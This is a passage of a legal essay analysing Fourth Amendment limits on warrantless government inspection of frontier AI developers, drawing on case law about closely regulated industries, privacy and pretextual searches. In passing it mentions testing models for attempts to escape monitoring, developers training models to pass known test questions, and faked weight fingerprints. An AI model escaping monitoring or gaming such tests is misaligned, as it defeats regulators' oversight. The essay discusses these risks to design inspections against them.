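> 3. *Timing.* Inspectors must visit each registered site at least twice a year, without notice, on dates a computer draws at random. They may make a further visit after a reported incident or a credible tip, or to check that the developer has corrected a violation, if the Secretary first records the reason in writing. They may enter offices from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on working days, and data centres at any hour while a covered model is training or running there.
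> 4. *Scope.* For each covered model, the developer must keep a log of computing use, a log of access to the weights, and the results of safety tests. Inspectors may read these records and examine the chips the developer uses for the model. They may also test the model on the developer's own machines for up to 40 hours a visit, using kinds of test that the Secretary has published.
> 5. *Copying.* Inspectors may copy the records in clause 4 and their own test results, up to one gigabyte a visit. They may not copy the weights.
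> 6. *Secrecy.* Inspectors may use what they learn only to enforce this Act. They may not disclose trade secrets, or work for another covered developer for two years.

Neither draft deals with what happens when a developer refuses entry, which raises problems of its own.

The first draft would fail even under the most lenient reading of *Burger*. "Any AI system" includes spam filters and dentists' scheduling software, so the draft covers about as many businesses as the workplace safety law in *Barlow's*. "Any federal official" includes people whose work has nothing to do with AI, such as park rangers. The New York junkyard law in *Burger* named the officials who could inspect, restricted them to business hours and limited them to certain records and stock, but the draft sets none of these limits.

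Sensible agency rules might not be enough to fix the first draft. The nuclear example suggests that rules can make up for a vague statute, but the Atomic Energy Act's inspection power concerns licensed activities, so Congress had already decided which businesses would face inspectors, whereas the first draft leaves even that decision to the agency.

The second draft is better, starting with its opening clause. A company planning a training run can estimate how much computing it will use, so it knows beforehand whether it will be covered. Nobody has to guess what counts as an "AI system", though Congress would have to update the computing threshold from time to time.

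Clause 2 would give front-desk staff something to check. It would also rule out the use of ordinary police officers as inspectors, which troubled Justice Brennan in *Burger*.

The timing clause provides the certainty and regularity that the quarry statute had and the junkyard law mostly lacked. Every site gets at least two visits, and no official chooses the dates. Under the chemical weapons law, the international inspectorate similarly picks lower-risk plants at random, for example by computer, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site. Random selection suits this purpose especially well because it preserves surprise while removing the inspector's discretion.

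The extra visits are the provision most open to abuse, because an official who disliked a company could treat any disgruntled former employee as a credible source. Requiring a written reason doesn't prevent that, but it commits the official to an explanation before the visit, which a judge can later compare with what the inspectors did. A cap on extra visits would protect developers more firmly. However, the U.S. Supreme Court did not require one in *Burger*, and a cap could let a company with a real emergency in its data centre refuse an inspection because it had already reached its limit for the year.

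The statute could allow inspections of data centres at any hour, because models train there overnight and the First Circuit accepted much the same argument about lobster boats. Offices are different because few people are there at night to answer inspectors' questions.

### One server, everything on it

Scope is the hardest part of the second draft to write. A liquor dealer's storeroom has walls, so both the inspector and the dealer can see where the authority to inspect it ends. A developer's server may hold the training log, staff salaries, unfinished research and many customers' conversations, which raise a further privacy question. A right to inspect "the server" would let an inspector read all of these.

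The older statutes contain a good solution, though it wasn't designed for computers. They require a business to keep a particular record and let inspectors see it. Inspectors may look at the records a gun dealer must keep and the guns in stock. The junkyard law similarly required a police book and let inspectors examine it. Clause 4 follows this pattern by giving inspectors access to three named records and nothing else. The developer could keep these records in a separate store that inspectors can read without going through the rest of the system.

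A company that writes its own log can falsify it. The junkyard officers could check for this by comparing the book with the cars in the yard. The closest equivalents for AI are the chips and the model itself, so clause 4 also lets inspectors examine them. Without those powers, the draft would be easier to defend in court, but companies could cheat much more easily.

The developer will argue, correctly, that this still lets inspectors see its research. The chemical weapons law generally excludes research data, along with pricing, sales and personnel data, unless the treaty requires otherwise. Congress could exclude research data because the treaty mainly concerns what plants make and store. At a frontier developer, the training run is both the research and what the government wants to regulate. An AI statute could exclude salaries and prices entirely, but it could exclude only some research,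 such as the written details of a training method when inspectors need only the computing log.

### Viewing, testing and taking away

Reading a gun dealer's sales records, test-firing a rifle and removing the stock are plainly different acts. The software equivalents are easier to confuse because an inspector could do all of them from the same keyboard.

| What the inspector does | What it can reveal | Main danger | A workable limit |
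|---|---|---|---|
| Views logs and records | Undeclared training runs; who opened the weights | Reading unrelated files | Named records in a separate store |
| Tests the model | Dangerous abilities; safeguards that fail | Open-ended questioning; dangerous answers | Published kinds of test, a time limit, the developer's machines |
| Takes the weights away | Nearly anything, with enough time and chips | Theft or leaks from the government's copy | A ban, or a separate warrant |

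Viewing is the closest to what courts have already approved. It is also the least revealing if the developer is dishonest.

Testing a model has no obvious limits, because the same text box accepts a request for a poem, a question about the company's unreleased products, or a question about how to culture a virus. Testing also creates information that did not exist until the inspector asked for it. A statute that said only that inspectors "may query the model" would specify the method of inspection but not its scope.

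It helps to limit the kinds of test inspectors can run. The Secretary might publish that inspectors will test for help with biological weapons, for hacking, and for attempts to escape monitoring. The exact questions should stay secret so that the developer can't train the model to answer them well. This secrecy is consistent with the notice requirement, since mine operators also know the safety standards in advance but not which tunnel the inspector will enter first.

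The 40-hour limit is cruder because software can send thousands of questions in an hour. A time limit alone won't confine a test, and a developer might worry that enough answers would let somebody train an imitation of its model. A statute could also cap the number of questions or the computing power used. It would also need to specify whether inspectors may have the safeguards switched off. Inspectors often need this to learn what the model can do, but it makes the session more dangerous, and a company could reasonably refuse if the statute didn't address the issue.

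Clause 5 of the second draft is flawed because it lets inspectors copy their own test results, including any usable recipe for a weapon that a model has given. It would be safer to let inspectors take the scores with them and leave the dangerous answers under seal at the developer's site.

Taking the weights would give the government the most information. Its own experts could examine the model for months, and the developer could not secretly substitute a less dangerous one. But a chemical inspector's sample is a small part of the stock, while a copy of the weights is the whole model. Copying removes nothing from the developer's system, and returning the drive later would not prove that nobody had made another copy. The government's copy would also create another place from which a dangerous model could be stolen, even though the law is meant partly to prevent such theft.

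Existing laws treat removing material as a separate matter from inspecting it. The gun statute allows officials on a routine inspection to seize records only if they are material evidence of a violation, and requires them to give the licence holder copies. The chemical weapons law bars sending samples that inspectors collect in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The NRC's *Inspections* rule for its fitness-for-duty programme is much broader, and lets officials "inspect, copy, or take away copies" of a company's records. Giving AI inspectors that power would be reasonable for computing logs but reckless for model weights.

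A limit on how much data inspectors may copy can help enforce the ban on copying weights without anyone having to judge what a file contains. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector limited to one gigabyte per visit would need 2,000 visits to copy it. A gigabyte can hold hundreds of thousands of pages of plain text, which should be enough for logs and scores. The limit cannot replace the ban, because compression would change these numbers somewhat and smaller models would take fewer visits to copy.

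Without taking the weights, inspectors can also check that a model is the one the company tested earlier. The developer's machine can compute a fingerprint of the weights file, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. The inspector can then compare it with the fingerprint of the tested model. The inspector would have to watch the computation or use trusted equipment, since a dishonest company could display the old string.

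Officials may need a copy of the model's weights when they have good reason to think that a company has falsified its tests. They could present those reasons to a judge, so Congress could require a warrant only for obtaining the weights. It could also require that the copy stay on a sealed machine at the developer's site while experts examine it.

### Data centres in several places

A warrant names the place to be searched. A statute that allows inspections without a warrant would have to specify which places inspectors may enter, because an AI developer may train a model in Texas, store a copy in Virginia and read the logs from both sites in San Francisco.

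The gun and pathogen laws treat multiple locations differently. A gun dealer pays for a separate licence for each place of business, and when a dealer sells at a gun show, inspectors there may examine only the guns and records connected with the show. The pathogen rule covers any site where a laboratory works with the pathogens. Clause 1 of the second draft is closer to the gun law because it relies on a register.

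A developer could leave a data centre off the register. Extending the inspection power to "any site where a covered model may be running" would cover unlisted sites, but it would also let an inspector enter almost any warehouse full of computers on a hunch. It seems better to require a warrant for unlisted sites. Evidence of a hidden data centre is also evidence of a violation, so a judge could issue a warrant based on it.

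Most registered sites would belong to cloud companies with many other customers. The statute could cover these companies directly, but only for the chips and usage records connected with a covered model, much as inspectors at a gun show must ignore the rest of the dealer's stock. Alternatively, it could require every contract for a large training run to permit inspection. The NRC's fitness-for-duty rule does something similar by making nuclear companies write into their contracts that officials may inspect the contractor's related records. If a cloud company signed such a contract, its consent to inspection would be much more real than that of the pawnbroker in *Biswell*.

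Remote access makes "place" ambiguous. If an inspector in San Francisco opens a log stored in Texas, it is unclear which site they have inspected and whether office hours apply. The second draft should specify this but doesn't. The simplest rule would set the hours by the inspector's location and let inspectors at any registered site read the three records for every site. They could then compare the sites' logs in one visit, before staff had time to alter them to match.

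An agency can get some answers without a visit. A gun dealer must respond within 24 hours to an official request about a particular gun in a criminal investigation. An AI agency could have a similar power to ask, for example, how many chips a named training run used on a given day, and send inspectors only to check the answers.

### Keeping the developer's secrets

When the NRC asked for comments on its access rule in 1978, one company wanted limits on inspectors' access to areas with proprietary information. The agency refused. Davis replied that federal employees already had a legal duty to protect such information, and that officials checked inspection reports for trade secrets before publishing the reports. Some utilities also wanted to see inspectors' personal histories and security investigations, to check that the inspectors met the plants' own standards. The NRC refused that too,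 because it did its own clearances.

AI developers would probably press both points harder. A reactor's design is valuable, but few people could build a reactor from what they remembered of a visit. An AI researcher who saw how a rival had trained its best model might be able to use the idea within weeks, without copying any files. Clause 6 therefore restricts where inspectors can work for two years afterwards. That is a long time in this field and might deter good candidates, so the agency would have to pay well.

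Limits on how officials use the information also matter. The chemical weapons law requires an FBI agent to accompany each inspection team but bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace-safety agency from joining, so a plant that admits treaty inspectors need not worry that one of them is there to look for environmental or workplace-safety violations. The "only to enforce this Act" language in clause 6 serves a similar purpose, though it would need exceptions for evidence of serious crime.

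These confidentiality duties would make inspections easier for a company to accept, but they would not make the first draft, or any other badly drafted inspection power, lawful. *Burger* requires a statute to limit inspections in time, place and scope, and the tracking rule in the charter-boat case failed despite a promise of confidentiality.

If courts decided that frontier AI was not closely regulated, the warrantless power would be invalid however carefully Congress had written it. Congress could prepare for this by adding a fallback clause to the second draft that requires inspectors to get an administrative warrant *ex parte*. A judge would issue the warrant on an affidavit showing that the visit complied with clauses 1 to 5, whereas the first draft has no such criteria to check an affidavit against. The chemical weapons law already works this way when an owner withholds consent, and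 its affidavit covers many of the same points, such as why the site was chosen and which dates and records the inspection covers.

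## Whose privacy an inspection may override

A statute that met every condition of the *Burger* test would overcome only the owner's objection. The test is based on the reduced expectation of privacy of someone who runs a closely regulated business, but a frontier developer's offices and servers also hold things that belong to its employees, suppliers and customers. Some of these people accepted the industry's rules when they took a job or signed a contract, while someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has not entered a regulated trade.

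### Jockeys and engineers

The Third Circuit's *Shoemaker v. Handel* (1986) extended the exception from premises to people. Five well-known jockeys objected to alcohol and drug tests in New Jersey that did not require suspicion of any individual. Every jockey had to take a breathalyser test each racing day. Officials also drew three to five names from an envelope, and those jockeys had to give urine samples after their last race.

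The court upheld both tests because in racing "the persons engaged in the regulated activity are the principal regulatory concern". The public bets on the races, so the rules that protect honest racing largely govern the jockeys. The jockeys held state licences and knew that officials already searched stables without warrants. The lottery gave officials no say in whom they tested, and the rules kept the urine results confidential, even from law enforcement.

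This reasoning fits AI researchers less well, because AI safety rules are mainly about the model. It fits better if the aim is to stop insiders from stealing model weights, since people with access pose much of that risk. For that purpose, a statute might plausibly let officials check bags and drives at the door of a secure site.

The Eighth Circuit's *Rushton v. Nebraska Public Power District* (1988) concerned two engineers whose employer, a public utility with a nuclear plant, fired them for refusing drug tests. They worked mostly at an office in another town and spent six or seven hours a month at the plant. The court still applied the exception for closely regulated industries, reasoning that people who work at a plant where guards control the entrance and watch those inside have already given up much of their privacy. It added that the utility used the results only to judge fitness for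 work and did not give them to the police. A researcher who usually works from home but can enter the room where a company keeps its model weights would be in a similar position.

Both cases are old, and later courts have mostly analysed such tests differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs*, testing public employees requires a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement, largely limited to compelling interests such as public safety and national security. In 1989, the Supreme Court cited public safety in upholding drug tests for railway workers after accidents (Annenberg Classroom's *Mandatory Drug Tests Of Rail Workers In Accidents Upheld*). Guarding a dangerous model would probably count as a special need. New Jersey's main reason for testing jockeys, public confidence in betting, is a weaker interest, so an AI regulator would be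 safer citing the nuclear case.

### Bedrooms at the racetrack

Racing also produced a clear limit on warrantless inspection. On December 9, 1997, twenty-four people working for New York's racing board, with a drug-sniffing dog, searched barns, vehicles and about 100 workers' dormitory rooms at Yonkers Raceway without a warrant. The board's regulation allowed searches of "rooms", and every licence holder had signed a waiver covering any premises they occupied at the track.

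In *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2002), the Second Circuit upheld searches of barns and vehicles at a racetrack but not of two workers' dormitory rooms. One worker had paid a deposit and used his room to change clothes and watch television. The other slept in his about four nights a week. The court treated the rooms as homes. It accepted that the workers' waivers lowered their expectation of privacy somewhat, but not enough to justify searching their rooms, and it thought that searching barns, vehicles and people at the track protected the sport well enough.

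The inspectors had found a hypodermic needle and syringes in one of those rooms, and the racing rules banned both. The room was off limits despite that evidence, even though it was on the grounds of a closely regulated business whose rules the occupant had accepted in writing. That seems to me the right reading of the exception, because the worker had accepted those rules for his job, and his bedroom was where he went when he wasn't working.

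However, the Second Circuit left open whether inspectors need a warrant to search living quarters used for business. It noted that there was no evidence of anyone doing business in the rooms, and that courts had allowed warrantless administrative searches of homes where business took place. The Ninth Circuit has since been stricter, barring Montana inspectors from the homes of massage therapists who work at home.

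### Researchers' messages and phones

A personal phone on a researcher's desk is probably more like the dormitory room than the barn. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, although they can search a handbag without one. The Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) attributes that rule to the phone's "vast quantities of personal information". Since an arrest alone generally doesn't allow police to search a phone, working at a regulated company probably doesn't allow inspectors to search one either.

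No court has applied the exception to AI researchers, so the positions in this table are inferences from the racetrack and phone cases. They assume a valid inspection statute.

| What the inspector wants to see | Nearest comparison | Likely position without a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs and test results | The barns | Open |
| A work channel about a covered model | The barns | Open if the statute names such records |
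| Private messages on a work account | Somewhere between the barns and the bedrooms | Uncertain |
| A researcher's own phone or laptop | The bedrooms | Closed, perhaps unless it is used for regulated work |
| A researcher's home | The bedrooms | Closed |

Staff messages are a difficult case because employees use the same chat system to discuss a failed safety test and to tell a manager about a miscarriage. The company owns the system and can usually read all of it, which weakens an employee's privacy claim against the company, but that doesn't mean an inspector should read all of it too. Congress could avoid most of the problem by requiring developers to keep discussions of training and release decisions in designated channels and letting inspectors read only those.

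Staff could evade that rule by moving sensitive discussions to their own phones. A statute that responded by opening every employee's phone to inspection would be hard to defend after the dormitory ruling. It would be better to ban sensitive discussions on personal phones. An inspector who found a release decision with no recorded discussion behind it, or a message saying "call me on my other number", could then use that evidence to ask a judge for a warrant to search a particular phone.

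One of the people the Yonkers team stopped and patted down was a visitor with no licence, the brother of a licence holder. The trial judge upheld the search because the brother had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy in a restricted area. The same rationale might justify screening a visitor at the door of a data centre, but it would be a poor reason to read the visitor's laptop.

### The company that owns the building

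Hosting a frontier developer would probably not make a cloud company closely regulated, just as renting out a gun shop does not make a landlord a gun dealer. The dormitory case shows that being inside a regulated site is not enough. Courts would look at the rules that govern the cloud company itself, and they have been reluctant to define a closely regulated industry broadly, as in the charter-boat case.

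Congress could require companies that host very large training runs to meet security standards, record computing use and verify their customers. Hosting those runs might then become a closely regulated business in its own right. A cloud company could choose whether to enter that business, much as a shopkeeper can choose whether to sell guns. Its ordinary work of hosting shops' websites and hospitals' records would not be part of the regulated business.

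An inspector might try to bypass the developer by asking the cloud company for the developer's files. For a long time the government had a good argument for this in the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 1976 when it held that a bank customer had no right to object to investigators obtaining the bank's records of his account.

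*Chatrie* narrowed that doctrine in June 2026. After a robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union that was robbed. Google's data led them to Okello Chatrie. The government argued that acquiring the data was not a search, partly because Chatrie had let Google collect it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3. It compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

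*Chatrie* concerned an individual's phone, and a court might not give a corporation's files the same protection. But a developer that rents servers has a strong argument that the weights on them are still its own. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for a different reason, would probably be receptive, since he compared stored data to a car left with a valet. The cloud company's own bills and usage logs, however, look more like the bank's records, which the Court distinguished in *Chatrie* without overruling the 1976 decision. The developer would have trouble objecting if inspectors obtained these records, though the cloud company could object on its own behalf, as the Los Angeles hotels did with their guest registers.

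### People who only used the product

Users have the best claim to have their information left out of an inspection. When Hans criticised the law in 2018, only the company could object if an inspector copied its customers' information. After *Chatrie*, customers can argue that they may object too. The exception for closely regulated industries depends on what a person in the trade should expect, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with a divorce has no reason to expect a federal AI inspector to read the conversation.

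The ruling's reach is unsettled. In May 2026, before the decision, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal ruling on whether users can reasonably expect privacy in their chatbot histories. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* argued that users can, because the conversations are so comprehensive and sensitive. *Chatrie*'s comparison with emails and documents supports their argument. I think a court that protects a draft letter in someone's email account would struggle to explain why the same draft loses protection when the person asks a chatbot to improve it.

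Some decisions go the other way. Fallon points to a 2025 ruling in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. That court did not have *Chatrie* to consider. A judge also held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude, partly because, as PYMNTS reports, the company may keep the data and share it with regulators. A government lawyer would cite that ruling, but it does not settle the constitutional question, because privilege is a separate doctrine with its own requirement of confidentiality.

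Congress has also protected some stored data by statute. The Stored Communications Act requires investigators to get a subpoena, a warrant or something in between, depending on the data they want from a communications or cloud company. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal investigators used a warrant in 2025 to make OpenAI identify a suspect whose name they did not know. They described him by a question he had asked ChatGPT about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. If investigators can use a warrant to find one unnamed user among hundreds of millions, it is hard to argue that inspectors need to browse everyone's conversations without one. An AI inspection law would have to state how its powers fit with the Act.

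Inspectors may still have a legitimate reason to look at real use, because safeguards that work in a test can fail when thousands of people try to get around them. Removing users' names would help but might not be enough. The first batch of data that Google gave the police had no names attached, and Gorsuch counted even that step as a search. People also tend to identify themselves in what they type. Under a safer design, the developer would report how often its safeguards failed, inspectors would check the counting method with conversations they had written themselves, and they would need a warrant to see real ones.

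### The model's own position

Current US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with their own rights, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* describes laws in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that deny personhood to AI. When an inspector questions a model or examines its weights, it is therefore the developer, not the model, who can object.

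Mind Matters' *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You* (2019) quotes L. M. LoPucki on an argument by another legal scholar, Shawn Bayern, that an algorithm put in control of a limited liability company can exercise the company's rights. LoPucki says these include freedom from unreasonable searches. This arrangement would make little difference to inspections, because the right would still be the company's, and a closely regulated company has reduced privacy whoever runs it.

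Giving an AI system its own Fourth Amendment rights would raise a harder problem, and writers on AI personhood have said little about it. As of October 2025, Stephen Martin's series *Legal Personhood for Digital Minds* had posts on the First and Fifth Amendments but none on the Fourth. Any answer has to be inferred from cases about people and companies.

How far an inspection could override an AI's own right to privacy would depend largely on where that right came from. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks advocates could base a claim to AI personhood on corporate rights cases. O'Keefe (2018), in *On the (In)applicability of Corporate Rights Cases to Digital Minds*, considers those cases a poor model, because corporations gained rights mainly through shareholders who already had them, and a digital mind has no obvious equivalent. A court that followed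 the corporate cases might also adopt their limits, including reduced privacy in a regulated industry. If the right belonged to the AI as an individual, its developer's choices would be a weaker reason to reduce it.

The gun dealer and the jockeys chose to work in regulated industries. A trained model makes no such choice, since its developer decides to build it and put it to work. Its position would be closest to that of a person affected by a regulatory scheme through no choice of their own. The Third Circuit limited its ruling to "voluntary participants" in a regulated industry, and declined to decide about drug tests for children required by law to attend school.

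Asking the AI for consent would not help much. Martin's *Legal Personhood—Three Prong Bundle Theory* proposes that a court should ask whether a digital mind can make an informed and voluntary choice to exercise a right, and a court could ask the same about giving one up. But a developer can train a model to welcome inspectors or to refuse them, so the model's answer might reflect its training more than its wishes. The racetrack workers' signed waivers did not make warrantless searches of their bedrooms lawful, even though the workers, unlike a model, could have taken jobs elsewhere.

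The government might reply that an AI has no privacy to lose, since its developer can record everything it does and examine its internal workings at will. The nuclear case partly supports this, because the engineers had less privacy at a plant where guards watched them. But the Supreme Court said in *Smith v. Maryland* that officials cannot always remove a right by lowering people's expectations, and an AI whose developer had watched it since training began would be an extreme example of lowered expectations. And under *Chatrie*, a company's ability to see something does not automatically give the government access to it.

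The case of the jockeys offers a better argument for inspection. The danger that the law addresses would lie in the model itself, so a right that prevented anyone from examining the model would defeat the law. The parties could still dispute how much to examine. A test for whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon resembles a breathalyser, because it looks for one thing. Interpreting a model's internal workings in general is closer to a brain scan, and Blitz (2017), in *Searching Minds by Scanning Brains*, finds considerable uncertainty about how the Fourth Amendment applies to brain scans. A model also has no obvious dividing line like the one between a barn and a bedroom. The same weights would hold both the dangerous ability and anything the AI might want to keep private, and copying them could amount to taking the AI into custody.

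A developer with something to hide would have a strong incentive to invoke its model's privacy. Courts generally let people assert only their own Fourth Amendment rights, so the developer could not simply assert the model's. Someone independent of the developer, perhaps a court-appointed guardian, would have to represent the model.

A government could still inspect an AI that had full privacy protection. Roland Camara was defending his home and had entered no regulated trade, but he could insist only that inspectors get an administrative warrant. An AI with the same rights could also demand a warrant, and a government with a published inspection plan could usually get one.

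## Refusal, forced entry and evidence of crime

Suppose Congress passes a law like the longer draft above, and an inspector without a warrant shows identification at a data centre but the site manager refuses to open the door. The draft has no provision for refusal, and a power to inspect does not automatically include a power to break in. In *Colonnade*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that agents acted unlawfully when they broke a caterer's lock, because Congress had chosen a fine as the penalty for refusal. The Court built on a remark in *Frank v. Maryland* that a city could fine someone for resisting an inspector without letting the inspector push past them.

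### What refusing can cost

| Consequence | Where it has applied | Main difficulty with an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Liquor dealers, mines | A small fine is trivial, and a huge one may scare the company out of contesting the law |
| Loss of licence | New York junkyards | Developers have no federal licence to lose yet |
| Court order | Mines | Staff may have time to change the logs |
| Arrest | Los Angeles hotels | The person arrested may be a receptionist following instructions |
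| Forced entry | Only where the law authorises it | Breaking down a door does not decrypt a file |

The court order is the easiest of these to defend, because a judge hears the company's objection before anyone enters. The mine safety law, set out in OpenJurist's *30 USC 818*, allows such an order for refusing entry, withholding information or not letting officials copy records. An AI statute would need to cover the last two as well, since a developer could admit an inspector and then refuse to unlock the logs.

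The drawback of going to court after a refusal is delay. In *Andrus v. P-Burg Coal Co., Inc* (1980), a coal company turned away federal officials who had no warrant. The officials left and the government sued, but the inspection still had not happened when the federal trial court in Indiana ruled.

The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Camara* that most local inspection laws authorised entry but not by force, and it did not expect its new warrant requirement to change that. Inspectors could break into a data centre only if a statute explicitly allowed it.

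Criminal penalties also need clear wording. Ira Cardiff was fined $300 for refusing a factory inspection under the food and drug law, but an appeals court reversed his conviction and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal, as FDA's *Alleged refusal to permit factory inspection* records. The law made refusing an inspection a crime but also required inspectors to get the owner's permission first, so an owner could hardly tell whether refusing was a right or an offence.

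Fines and arrests that come before any review are the most open to legal challenge. In *Patel*, as the New York Times reported, Justice Sotomayor objected that a hotel owner could refuse to hand over the guest register only "at his or her own peril". *Supreme Court Jurisprudence of the Personal* recounts the Ninth Circuit's related worry that the police who demanded the register also enforced the penalty for withholding it.

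Closely regulated businesses have no general right to prior review, so Congress could probably fine them for refusing a valid inspection. But the first AI developer to refuse would want to dispute that it is closely regulated. At $1 million a day, the figure in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, a 90-day court case would cost it $90 million in fines if it lost. Congress could avoid this by suspending fines until a judge had ruled.

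An officer could guard the evidence in the meantime, as the Supreme Court suggested for hotel registers in *Patel*. Stanford Law School notes Justice Scalia's objection that police at the reception desk would hurt business and frighten guests. That objection is weaker for a data centre, which has no guests.

### Twenty officers at a body shop

Inspectors may be police officers, as they were in *Burger*, and they may act on evidence of crime they find during a proper inspection. But there are limits on how and why they search, and both were at issue in the Eleventh Circuit's *William H. Bruce, III v. Kevin Beary* (2007).

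In January 2001 a customer told the sheriff's office in Orange County, Florida, that the identification numbers on a car from Bruce's repair shop and salvage yard did not match. Florida law let officers inspect the shop's vehicles and records without a warrant during business hours. In an earlier inspection, two men had politely looked at records for about 15 minutes. This time, by Bruce's account, which the court had to accept at that stage, about 20 officers, some in SWAT uniforms, surrounded the premises and went in with guns drawn. They lined employees up along a fence, searched pockets and purses, and cut open some of the cars with chainsaws. That evening they got a warrant and took away seven pallets of property.

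The Eleventh Circuit held that the officers could inspect without a warrant even though a complaint had made them suspicious. But they did not need to block exits or carry shotguns to check titles and serial numbers, so if a jury believed Bruce's account, the search was unreasonable even if the statute was valid.

The court also left open whether the inspection was a pretext for some other purpose. One officer had testified that "[m]y intent was to shut down a chop shop", a place that dismantles stolen cars. Employees had offered paperwork showing where the vehicles came from, but the officers had shown little interest in it. Prosecutors later dropped every charge.

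Other courts have also found inspections excessive. The Eleventh Circuit cites cases in which officers inspected a bar more than 100 times without records to justify it, an officer opened a trucker's briefcase during a regulatory stop, and eight armed officers searched a taxidermist's office and home under a law that covered only books and records. An AI inspector entitled to read a training log would make the same mistake as the officer who opened the briefcase if they also searched an engineer's bag.

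### A tip about a truck

Suspicion causes more trouble when it is the only reason for the inspection. On October 7, 2021, an Illinois state trooper with a drug dog learned from another agency that a truck on the interstate might be carrying narcotics. He waited for it with a second dog handler, stopped it at 3:16 a.m. and checked the driver's papers under the state's trucking law. His dog then signalled that it smelled drugs, and he found 15 kilograms of cocaine.

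In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled for the driver in *United States of America v. Ausencio Martinez*, which the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Seventh Circuit Update Part 1* (2026) calls a rare Fourth Amendment win. The majority put the burden on the government to show that the inspection scheme was valid and that the trooper's purpose was not solely to investigate a crime. The trooper had not been on routine patrol and admitted choosing the truck because of the tip, and the government offered no regulatory reason for the stop.

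The dissenting judge thought the trooper had two purposes, since he did carry out the paper inspection and followed the correct procedure. The dissent relied on a 1983 case in which customs officers with a tip about marijuana boarded a sailboat to check its documents. The Supreme Court upheld that search, seeing little logic in letting officials examine ordinary vessels but not those of suspected smugglers. Judge Carnes had made much the same argument in Bruce's case: "The more reason to believe a crime has been committed, the better."

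That is a good argument against treating suspicion as a bar to inspection, but it is weaker against the rule in *Martinez*, which concerns the purpose of the visit. The government did not argue that the tip alone justified an ordinary traffic stop, so without the trucking law the trooper had no lawful basis for stopping the truck.

The majority distinguished the sailboat case partly because the boating law served criminal enforcement as well as regulation, and the government had not shown that the trucking law did. The dissent objected that this gives people less protection when a legislature is trying to catch criminals. I think the objection is right. If Congress named chip smuggling as one target of an AI inspection law, that might help the government under *Martinez*, but if general crime control became the law's main purpose, the exception for administrative searches would not apply.

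The outcome could also depend on location. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled against a very similar stop of a truck in 2017. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, said in 1992 that a specific suspicion does not by itself make an inspection unlawful. If the same tip led inspectors to a San Francisco office and a Texas data centre, courts could therefore rule differently on the two inspections.

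### Missing chips and false test results

Suppose an AI inspector on a randomly scheduled visit checks chip serial numbers and finds that 2,000 chips are missing. The computing log shows they went offline soon after delivery, which suggests that someone shipped them abroad without an export licence. Checking the chips was part of the inspector's job, so the discovery would not make the inspection unlawful. But the longer draft's secrecy clause would bar the inspector from telling the Commerce Department or a prosecutor unless Congress added an exception for serious crime.

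An inspection could reveal fraud in much the same way. The safety-test records might show that a model failed a test its developer had told investors it passed. The statute names those records, so the inspector could read them, but the statute would not let the inspector search the finance department's email. Investigators could use the failed test to help get a criminal warrant for the email.

If export officials already suspected smuggling and asked the AI agency to get them into the building, the visit would look a lot like the truck stop. It would be safer for the officials to seek their own warrant and for the AI agency to keep to its schedule. The draft's provision for extra visits after a "credible tip" needs similar care, because a tip about an undeclared training run concerns the Act but a tip that an executive is lying to investors may not.

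What officials do after an inspection can also be evidence of its purpose. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Landau v. The City of Daytona Beach* (2023), detectives spent seven months investigating a towing company over a stolen car, interviewed ten witnesses and obtained an arrest warrant for its president. On the day they arrested him, they searched the premises under the same Florida inspection law. The court thought a jury could find that the inspection was a pretext, partly because no regulatory proceedings had followed. An AI agency that finds that chips are missing should therefore pursue the breach of its own rules, even if prosecutors are more interested in the smuggling.

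### When the inspection law is invalid

Courts usually exclude evidence from a criminal trial if officials obtained it by violating the defendant's Fourth Amendment rights. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception that matters a great deal for any new inspection law.

On July 5, 1981, a Chicago detective visited a wrecking yard and asked for its licence and purchase records. An employee could find neither, but produced a pad listing about five purchases and let him look at the cars. Three were stolen and a fourth had no identification number. The next day, a federal judge struck down the Illinois law that authorised the inspection, in a case brought by other businesses. The Illinois courts then excluded the evidence from the yard.

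The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, 5 to 4, assuming without deciding that the law was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and a detective who reasonably follows a statute has done nothing that needs deterring. The majority also did not think that losing some prosecutions would make legislators more careful. It considered having a law struck down a stronger deterrent, and Illinois had rewritten this one. The new version allowed at most six routine inspections in six months, each lasting no more than 24 hours, and a federal appeals court upheld it.

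The *Krull* majority said that officers cannot rely on a statute if the legislature "wholly abandoned its responsibility to enact constitutional laws", or if a reasonable officer should have known that the statute was invalid. It also declined to excuse an officer who mistakenly goes beyond what a statute allows. *Krull* therefore did not make the cocaine in *Martinez* admissible, because the fault lay in how the trooper used the law.

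Justice O'Connor, dissenting, said the ruling gave legislatures a "grace period" for unconstitutional searches. She pointed out that the Fourth Amendment was largely a reaction to a statute, the Act of Parliament that authorized writs of assistance. She argued that a bad statute may affect thousands of people, compared with usually one for a bad warrant. She also asked why a defendant would challenge a law if winning the argument did not keep the evidence out. The majority answered that defendants could still argue that the officer's reliance on the statute was unreasonable, and that businesses could sue before anyone searched them.

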